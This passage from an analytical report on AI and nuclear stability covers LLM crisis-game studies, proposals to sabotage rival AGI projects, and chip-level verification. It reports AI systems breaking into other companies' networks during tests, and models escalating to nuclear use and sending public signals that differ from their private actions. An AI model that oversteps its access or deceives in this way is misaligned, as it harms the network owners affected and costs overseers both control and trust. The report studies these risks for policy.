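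AI may make such attacks easier to prepare by finding weaknesses in software faster than people can. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Military command systems are much harder targets because they are older and more isolated. The United States can also send launch orders by several routes, including radio from aircraft. Replacing old equipment with modern digital technology will make command systems more reliable but may also give attackers more software to exploit.

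Even a promising cyber weapon is a poor basis for a first strike. Suppose 250 warheads would survive, and the attacker thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of blocking every order to fire them. On average he faces 25 warheads, but the actual number would be either zero or, with a 10 per cent chance, all 250. He cannot test the weapon on the real system without risking discovery, and the enemy may unknowingly fix the vulnerability at any time. British submarines also carry handwritten instructions from the prime minister for use if the captain concludes that the government no longer exists. An attack on communications cannot block these instructions because they are already on board.

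The more likely danger is how a government reacts when it finds an intruder in its network. It may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to cut its communications, since both begin with the same break-in. If it fears losing the ability to give orders later, it has a reason to give them sooner or to let local commanders fire on their own authority. In a conventional war, an enemy might also attack a satellite because it helps aim ordinary weapons or shoot down short-range missiles. If the same satellite warns of nuclear attack, its loss could look like the start of one. A system like Perimeter uses a broken communications link as part of the evidence that the leadership is dead.

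### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 examined what language models choose when given nuclear decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. The opponent saw only the resulting action and could not know that it was unintended.

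| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

*Share of each model's games in which it reached at least that level.*

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised its choice to the top of the scale. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The same accident would have done far less harm if it had happened to a side that was still exchanging protests.

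No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with a deadline, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game. In one of these, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

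Each model played only about 14 games, counting both sides of the match against itself, so a single game changes a model's percentages by about seven points. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Every game also produced a winner, which may have made concessions look like mistakes when they would not be for a real leader with cities to lose.

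*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping others from acquiring them. Changing the country in the leader's role and adding sentences that raised the pressure turned these into 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

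In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and actual use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers. The average rate of threats or use was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by at most eight percentage points.

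The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would miss this variation. Asking five times would reveal it, but consistent answers do not prove good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

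The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether models are more aggressive than people. Some differences between countries may be reasonable. Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use against a conventional invasion. Multiple choice also leaves out options that a real adviser would suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, mostly to combine or qualify the listed options. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which both papers cite, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

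Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most of their games, while those of Jensen and colleagues hardly ever did. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted nuclear use over whole games, which lasted nearly 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 27 per cent of such games, still far below the 64 to 86 per cent he found. The rest of the difference probably comes from the repeated contest, in which each side responds to the other's last move, and from differences in models and instructions. A single question is therefore a poor test of an adviser that would work through a whole crisis. Neither study tested a system that any government uses, with its own data, instructions and human staff.

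### Could AI give leaders more time?

AI could also make warning systems safer. A program that compares satellite, radar and other data within seconds might shorten the early steps of the timetable from eight minutes to five, giving the leader three more minutes to think. If trained on examples, it might recognise rare causes of false alarms, such as sunlight on clouds. It could also monitor for preparations that would probably come before a large attack, such as submarines leaving port together. If it found none, the leader would have good reason to distrust a sudden alarm.

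In the example of the ordinary year, if a program cut false alarms from one every ten years to one every hundred, an alarm would still have only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. But leaders would face a tenth as many false alarms, which is probably the largest benefit AI could bring to nuclear warning.

The extra minutes help only if governments use them to check the warning. A military that fears losing its missiles may use a faster system to launch sooner. The Soviet program RYaN is a warning about using AI to search for attack preparations, because it also collected many small signs and fed data into a computer. A program that looks for evidence of an attack will find some, so it also needs to give proper weight to evidence against one.

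It is harder to test a warning program for missed attacks than for false alarms. Engineers can run the program alongside the existing system for years and count its false alarms, but they cannot count the real attacks it would have missed, because there have been none. They may not know, then, whether a program that rarely raises the alarm would detect a real attack. A country with submarines at sea can accept that risk, since it could still retaliate after an attack its sensors had missed. A country that depends on launching its silo missiles before they are hit cannot accept it, and would probably set the program to raise the alarm on weaker evidence.

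## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme

Governments may also come to fear a rival's AI research even if it has not yet improved the rival's nuclear forces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, a step short of superintelligence. Some analysts expect the first state with AGI to gain so much power that its rivals would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed.

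### Why AGI might be the most feared breakthrough

Most new weapons improve one part of a country's forces. AI that could do the work of scientists and engineers might improve missile defences, drones and cyber weapons at the same time, and keep producing new weapons faster than a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this speed matters more than any particular weapon.

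In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five national security problems that AGI could create. The first was the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", which would give the first state to have it a decisive advantage. Their list is quoted in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, describes four advantages that enthusiasts expect from AGI:

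- military and cyber weapons that other states could not defend against;
- defences that could stop even a large nuclear attack;
- explosive economic growth;
- tools for manipulating an adversary's politics.

The second would end mutual vulnerability outright.

American and Chinese AI systems are probably only months apart, a gap that seems too small for either country to dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gap could widen abruptly once AI systems design their successors without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion". If research then went ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. This assumes that every part of research speeds up equally, including experiments that have to wait for scarce chips.

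Recursive AI development could also produce a system that nobody controls, so even a country's allies might want to stop it. Reassuring other countries is difficult because a government cannot easily bind itself to keep its promises. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, Russia would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

### Reasons to doubt a decisive lead

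James Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem underlies much of this theory, doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that to do so, AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Thousands of untested steps would have to go right, so even AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

Small differences in untested details can greatly change an attack's chance of success. If an attack has 1,000 independent steps that must all work, and each is 99.9 per cent reliable, it has a 37 per cent chance of success. At 99.99 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent. To tell these cases apart, a planner would have to know the reliability of each step to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Real plans include backups, so a single failure need not ruin them, but the backups also need testing.

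Some defences can work even against a more intelligent attacker. A general who chooses a route by tossing a coin in private is unpredictable to any computer. A country worried about submarine-hunting drones in the oceans could put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. It could also smuggle nuclear weapons into the enemy's territory, which would make missile defence irrelevant but would be extremely dangerous. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise predicts that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened.

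Adopting AGI would also take time. Mueller assumed in 2025 that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years after AGI arrived to integrate it widely. Greater wealth would not necessarily bring control over other countries either. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very risky for the United States. Fearon accepts, however, that AGI could help a state seize less vital territory or gain an early advantage in a war over Taiwan.

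Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, expect no substantial gap between the major powers' breakthroughs. Most AI development is commercial and fairly public, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have caught up quickly despite American export controls. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. In that case, sabotaging the American programme would deprive China of technology it could steal.

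Fearon's argument about nuclear forces is stronger than the argument from imitation. A country can protect its ability to retaliate in many ways that require no AI, whereas the past speed of imitation is weak evidence of what would happen during recursive self-improvement. Fearon also warns against assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. On that assumption, no defence would be enough, and the only logical policy would be to destroy all advanced AI research, including one's own.

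### When leaders might attack

Leaders have to act on what they expect, so they could attack over a breakthrough that never comes. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that would make a preventive attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI quotes the main finding of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*: the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

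These conditions closely match those in the bargaining models. If AGI spread slowly through the economy, or a rival could copy it within months, a government would have much less reason to attack.

The finding creates a dilemma for government advisers. Officials need to understand what AI might do to prepare for it, but those who expect it to be decisive may be readier to attack. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating AGI's military potential. He admits that its government has limited influence over how AGI is described, because AI companies make large claims to attract investors.

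Specialists disagree about whether a faster race would make an attack more likely. Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that competitive pressure is already leading companies to neglect safety and security. Faster progress would shorten the period Kreps worries about but also leave less time to correct a mistaken report about a rival. Her argument therefore depends more on openness than on speed.

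American analysts already discuss military strikes on Chinese data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems. In August 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged policymakers to hold an exercise on what might lead the United States to act against a Chinese AGI project, and how it would do so. It also recommended putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. Holding an exercise falls far short of deciding to attack, but Chinese planners can also read the recommendation.

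### How MAIM would work

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to turn this fear into deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, and so would have less reason to try. They argued that the superpowers were already close to this position because large AI projects are easy to sabotage.

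The clearest trigger is an intelligence recursion. Using AI to assist human researchers would not count, but a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on its own would. Rivals could then respond in steps:

1. Spies watch the project and find out how it works.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces an AI system, so that the result performs badly.
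3. Open cyber attacks disable the data centres' cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI, or a wider conflict.

The proposal sets several conditions meant to keep threats of sabotage from leading to war. Governments would discuss in advance which activities they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would not fortify them so heavily that they seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance. Over time, they would add inspections and ways to check where advanced chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version needs no treaty, though they consider one with verification and enforcement more stable. They hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could agree on something better.

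### Why it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work very differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival's AI project is too dangerous |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities and much of its population | The project, or some time |
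| What the threat depends on | Weapons that survive a first strike | Continued access to the project's computers, staff or suppliers |
| What happens if the threat fails to deter | Both sides may suffer devastation | The threatening state must stop the project or risk domination |

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But MAIM is preventive, because the rival may not be about to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war.

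They also consider it unfair to judge MAIM by whether it assures retaliation, since it does not rely on retaliation. This is a good answer to critics who simply list differences from the nuclear case. But nuclear retaliation would still be possible after the enemy's first move, whereas MAIM has to work before the rival succeeds, because nobody could punish a rival that had gained the power to dominate everyone else. If AGI left nuclear forces intact, as Fearon expects, retaliation would remain possible, but the case for sabotaging the project would be weaker.

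### Would a threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the commentary's objection is that a state which gives in to the threat loses its AI project, which is about what it would lose if its rivals carried out the threat, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed.

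Suppose a state's AI project costs 10 and success is worth 100. If the only penalty for failure is losing the project, the state should continue as long as its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If failure also brings a confrontation that does 50 worth of damage, it needs a chance above 40 per cent. If the state expects that stopping would let a rival dominate it, it will accept a lower chance of success in both cases.

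Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow its research. It might also choose less dangerous methods if other states threatened to sabotage only the most dangerous ones. If it still refused inspections and negotiations, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions and could consider stronger measures.

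The first two points are sound, though they describe delay and steering more than deterrence. The third relies on threatening something worse than sabotage. To stop the most determined rival, MAIM therefore needs a believable threat to fight a wider conflict, so it has much of the credibility problem that its supporters say it avoids.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics, object that the victim of a secret attack might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can fear losing its project without knowing which rival would be responsible. This answer works for deterrence in general, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. Sabotage cannot serve as a warning if the rival's engineers blame the failed training run on a software fault.

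### Where is the line, and who could see it?

Critics say MAIM lacks a clear threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague, so they propose recursion as the threshold instead. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. For instance, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

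The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national power failure, but the human share of AI research could shrink gradually inside a company's offices. If AI did its part of the work instantly but people still did a tenth of the original work at the old pace, research could go at most ten times faster, or 100 times faster if they did a hundredth. The danger therefore grows most when the human share is already small, which is also when outsiders would find it hardest to measure.

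David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections allow months to years. IAPS agrees that a process of that length would probably give China time to notice and react, but says that an unexpected leap, for example from a much better algorithm, could catch it unprepared. If the threshold proved too late, states could choose an earlier one, but they would then have to threaten sabotage over research that looks much more like ordinary commercial work.

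Jason Ross Arnold points out that rivals' progress is hard to observe and might come in sudden jumps. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. But Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike. An inspector might need access to algorithms and training data to tell them apart, and that access would expose military and commercial secrets. Checking the number and location of chips would expose less, but it would not show whether people or AI systems were directing the research.

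Even accurate information might not calm a race. A state that learned it was far ahead could be careful, but one that learned its rival was about to succeed might start sabotage at once or rush to release an unsafe system of its own.

### Can sabotage reach the whole programme?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the RAND critics, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of equipment in enormous data centres, which give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. They add that security at most AI laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

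An attacker might have to hit a few sites or hundreds, depending on how widely the project has spread its computing. If the project's pace is proportional to the computing power it has left, destroying 15 of 20 equal-sized data centres would make the remaining work take four times as long. Destroying 15 of 200 would make it take only about 8 per cent longer. Spreading one training run over many distant sites makes it less efficient, so a state would have to give up some speed to protect the project from attack. Destroying data centres would not erase what the researchers have learned, and copies of an existing AI system may survive elsewhere.

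In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, showing that conventional weapons can damage such buildings. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether China or the United States would dare to bomb the other's territory in peacetime.

Defending an AI programme conflicts with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to sabotage it. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller discusses three ways to discourage an attack: protecting the programme, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Protection makes an attack less promising, but it may convince the rival to strike before the protection is complete. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more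 resilient, which is nearly the opposite of leaving it open to sabotage. Leaving it open would also be hard, since private companies own most of it and have good commercial reasons to protect their systems.

The threat of retaliatory sabotage may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might accept the loss of its weaker programme in order to cripple the leader's. MAIM is therefore least "mutual" when one side is far ahead, which is also when the other side has the strongest reason to attack.

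### From a damaged computer to a war

Nuclear weapons probably make a large, open attack on American or Chinese data centres unattractive, but a small or secret one might look much safer. Mueller argues that there must be some level of sabotage too limited to bring nuclear retaliation, but nobody knows in advance what that level is. An attacker who misjudged it, or whose secret operation became public, could start a conflict that neither government planned.

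Rehman and colleagues fear that bad intelligence could lead to attacks on projects that are not close to superintelligence. They also describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking dominance is the one coercing everybody else. They accept that governments do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes.

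MAIM's proponents mainly reply that the danger of war comes from the AI race, not from MAIM. Countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leading AI programmes or stealing their systems. Agreed steps of sabotage would at least give governments options to try before bombing and a way to show how worried they were.

MAIM did not create the motive to attack, but it could make attacks more frequent, because a government will act on weaker evidence if sabotage is widely accepted and does the attacker little harm. In the earlier calculation based on Debs and Monteiro's model, a government attacked once it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of a real threat. If secret sabotage harmed the attacker only a fiftieth as much as the breakthrough would, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent, and as many as 49 attacks in 50 could be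 mistakes. A corrupted training run does much less harm than a bombed reactor, so more mistakes would not necessarily cause more suffering, unless one of them escalated. Sabotage may also end cooperation with inspectors, as the strikes on Iran did.

### Why fear of disaster might not slow the race

Many people would expect the risk of a global catastrophe to make governments more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first circulated in December 2025, explains why it might not. Two states are racing to release AGI. The first to do so pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$, the system is safe and produces a prize $V$, of which the slower state gets a share $S$. Otherwise, there is a disaster that costs each state $D$. Going first is worth

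$$(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

and coming second is worth

$$S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected cost of disaster, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both, so it makes no difference to the choice. Going first is better whenever

$$V>\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

Suppose that $I$ is 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, each state would lose 100 in a disaster, and the winner takes the whole prize. A state should then go first if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but it can expect to gain from releasing the system only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". There, a state releases AGI although it expects to lose, because it expects to lose even more by coming second. If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the upper limit rises to about 251, while the lower one stays at 1.25. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without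 making either state hold back.

For comparison, Tan gives a threshold for a nuclear first strike. Here $\pi$ is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, $D$ is the cost of retaliation, and waiting preserves a peace worth 0. A strike makes sense only if

$$V>\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

The prize would again have to exceed 26.25 if the chance of disarming the enemy were 80 per cent, and 405 if it were 20 per cent. Retaliation deters because a government can avoid it by not attacking. In Tan's AGI race, however, a government that waits faces the same risk of disaster, caused by its rival, and gets none of the prize.

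The race becomes even more dangerous if each state thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a government believes that its AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. It should then go first even if winning brings no other benefit, because it expects to reduce the risk of disaster. Both governments can believe that their own system is safer, although at least one must be wrong.

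### Does the winner take everything?

Tan assumes that the first state with safe AGI dominates its rival completely. If the slower state instead received 30 per cent of the prize, the value needed to justify going first would rise from 1.25 to only about 3, and at 45 per cent it would rise to 12.5. The suicide region disappears only when the slower state gets about 49 per cent, and with equal shares neither state would give up anything to go first. The expected loss from disaster cancels out at all these shares, so the model can produce a dangerous race even without total domination.

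Doubts about AGI's military value still matter because they reduce the total gain states can expect from it, as well as changing how states would divide that gain. If the slower state keeps its nuclear deterrent, the winner cannot simply take its territory. Rapid imitation would limit the winner's advantage even more, since a state that can copy a safe system within months might get nearly half the benefits without most of the cost.

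The result depends more on another assumption, that the rival will certainly release its system if this state waits. Suppose instead that the rival might not release it, and that nothing changes if neither state releases a system.

| Chance that the rival goes ahead | Prize that justifies going first |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 13.75 |
| 0% | 26.25 |

*Same figures as above, with the winner taking the whole prize.*

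If the rival might hold back, the size of the disaster again affects a state's decision to race. This helps to explain why RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more hopeful result. In Tan's summary, both states can stably choose safe development if losing control of AGI would do them more harm than being first would do them good. That model covers states that can still choose whether to race, while Tan describes a race already under way. He also predicts that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still gain as much. Such a disaster might slow it, however, if it convinced each government that the other had become more cautious.

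Tan's states can only go first or come second, so his model cannot show whether MAIM would work. Sabotage would give a state a third option. If it had a 90 per cent chance of stopping a rival's project, the prize needed to justify going first would rise to 23.75. Reliable sabotage could thus make fear of disaster a deterrent again. Unreliable sabotage would do much less, and a state that expected an attack might hurry to finish before it came.

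*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, includes sabotage as a choice for the United States and China. In the model, the two countries would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is that they sabotage each other. Adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. So does letting the two countries interact repeatedly, which in many other models makes cooperation easier.

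## Measures that could keep deterrence stable

A state is most tempted to attack preventively or race recklessly when it expects to lose everything by coming second. It can reduce that loss on its own by making sure it could still retaliate, whatever its rival invents. It can also try to reassure the rival, or agree with it on limits that both can verify.

### Keeping retaliation secure

| Measure | How it helps | Main cost | Who tends to object |
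|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of basing | One breakthrough cannot expose every weapon | Tens or hundreds of billions of dollars | Taxpayers, and people who live near the bases |
| Decoys | The attacker has to aim at many false targets | Little money, but constant effort to keep them convincing | Treaty negotiators, who need an honest count |
| Redundant command links | Launch orders get through after an attack | Aircraft, satellites and cables that duplicate one another | Armed services that would rather share one network |
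| More warheads | More of them survive the same attack | The warheads, and the rival's response to them | Rivals and arms control groups |

President Carter's plan to shuttle MX missiles among shelters shows how a country can hide its missiles and still let a rival count them. The Air Force designed the shelters with roof openings so that Soviet satellites could confirm that each group of 23 held only one missile. It would then have closed the roofs and moved the missile. The main opposition came from within the United States, where ranchers in Nevada and Utah objected to losing land and water, and the Mormon church came out against the plan in 1981.

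Better command links cost less than new missiles and may do as much to keep deterrence stable. If a country can send a launch order by three independent routes, each with a 70 per cent chance of surviving an attack, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will survive. A 10 per cent chance of a fault that disables all three lowers this to 88 per cent, so the routes should share as little equipment and software as possible.

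*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to sort the information. One of the strategy's five lines of work is to bring nuclear command and control into the same system. This might give a president better information, but an enemy who attacked the network in a conventional war would also be attacking nuclear command, perhaps without meaning to.

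Advance notice of rocket launches can make false alarms rarer if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. Such notice costs almost nothing and is easy to verify, because a rival can check whether the rocket appears when and where its owner said it would.

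### When protection looks like a threat

How a country bases new weapons largely determines whether a rival feels threatened by them. Suppose a country adds 200 accurate warheads. If it puts them on 20 missiles in silos, it could use them to attack 100 enemy silos, but the enemy could destroy nearly all 200 with only 40 warheads. Both sides therefore have a reason to fire first. If the country instead puts the warheads on 200 mobile missiles, the enemy has no easy target, so the country is under less pressure to fire first.

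The United States and Russia accepted this reasoning in START II, signed in 1993 to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles. They could have verified the ban by using satellites to count silos and inspectors to count warheads. But the treaty never took effect, and Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. A similar ban would be harder to agree on now, because Russia has invested heavily in its multiple-warhead Sarmat missile.

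Sending launchers and submarines out in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack. Keeping a third of them out all the time would avoid the sudden change, but it would wear out equipment faster, cause more accidents and tire the crews.

Some ways of restoring the ability to retaliate are dangerous in themselves. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that a country afraid of AI taking over its missiles' communications could program them before launch and then cut off contact. That would prevent a takeover but also rule out any later correction. He doubts that leaders would plan a first strike outside a crisis, even if their chances improved. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike. In that situation, a force that can safely wait is more valuable than one that can only fire quickly.

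### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea of a force that can safely wait to AI. Submarines that can ride out a nuclear attack spare a president from having to launch on warning. Their Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, would similarly prepare the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. It has two parts:

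- making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less;
- developing ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. Washington could start without a treaty or inspections. The main drawback is that American research would slow. If spreading out data centres and adding backups slowed it by a tenth, a three-year project would take four months longer, which might be much of the American lead. AI companies would have to accept some of that delay, and those who want the United States to win the race would probably object to it.

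An unsigned blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), says that Frelinger and Mueller doubt intelligence agencies could tell when a rival was close to AGI, yet that their strategy relies on those agencies to spot dangerous new weapons in time. A fleet of drones is easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does research. But the agencies might get no warning at all of software that finds missile launchers in existing satellite pictures.

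If the United States were losing, the strategy would depend on its countermeasures keeping up with the rival's weapons. They could plausibly keep up if each weapon takes years to build and deploy, but this is much less plausible if AI keeps producing new weapons faster than anyone can counter them. In that case, resilient data centres would matter less than submarines and mobile missiles that the new weapons could not find.

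Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, proposes a more conciliatory approach in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and might work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would collect better intelligence on the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would strengthen its society against AI-related harm, with better cyber security, protected infrastructure and practice at operating when systems fail. Mazarr also wants each side to have many ways to retaliate, so that neither could expect to attack the other's AI programme without facing retaliation.

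The promise would be easy to make, but nobody could verify it, because secret sabotage can look like a software fault. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. Keeping pace is also difficult, because neither side knows exactly how far the other has progressed. If each aims for a small lead as a margin of safety, both will be trying to stay ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Mazarr replies that there is unlikely to be a single moment when this happens. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and its practical benefits to take years. Bargaining theory supports him if he is right about the pace, since a rising state can keep the peace through concessions when power shifts slowly. But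 Mazarr himself says that a single, profound threshold could change everything, so his plan, though good for gradual progress, is weak against the sudden leap that its critics fear most.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

A government might trust a rival's promise more if the rival's own computers enforced it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small extra processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing and limit what the chip did in future. If somebody tampered with the case, the device would disable itself. The uses they consider include guaranteeing other states' sovereignty and the balance of power. In principle, such devices could also enforce a promise not to use AI to undermine a rival's nuclear forces.

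Each side would first have to believe that the device had no back door. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this kind of duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent. Inspectors from both blocs would also watch the factories, and an international body would keep a register of chip plants, important chips and large data centres.

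The inspectors would test a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ altered devices would be $1-0.999^n$.

| Altered devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

The system would therefore be good at catching a state that tried to train a huge AI system in secret, which takes a great many chips, but poor at catching small violations. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model. Searching satellite pictures for missile launchers might also need relatively few chips, which could include ones made before the system existed. The processor would also have trouble recognising the forbidden task, because looking for a launcher involves much the same calculations as looking for a delivery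 lorry. A rule about how much computing a project may use would be far easier to enforce than one about its purpose.

A state that thought it was losing could try to break the seals, but it would then lose the chips while its rival kept its own. This is an advantage over a written promise. However, the state could prepare by hoarding unregistered chips, so the register matters as much as the device.

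Opposition would come from chip companies as well as governments. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-down features in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chips had such features and argued publicly against adding them.

### The end of New START

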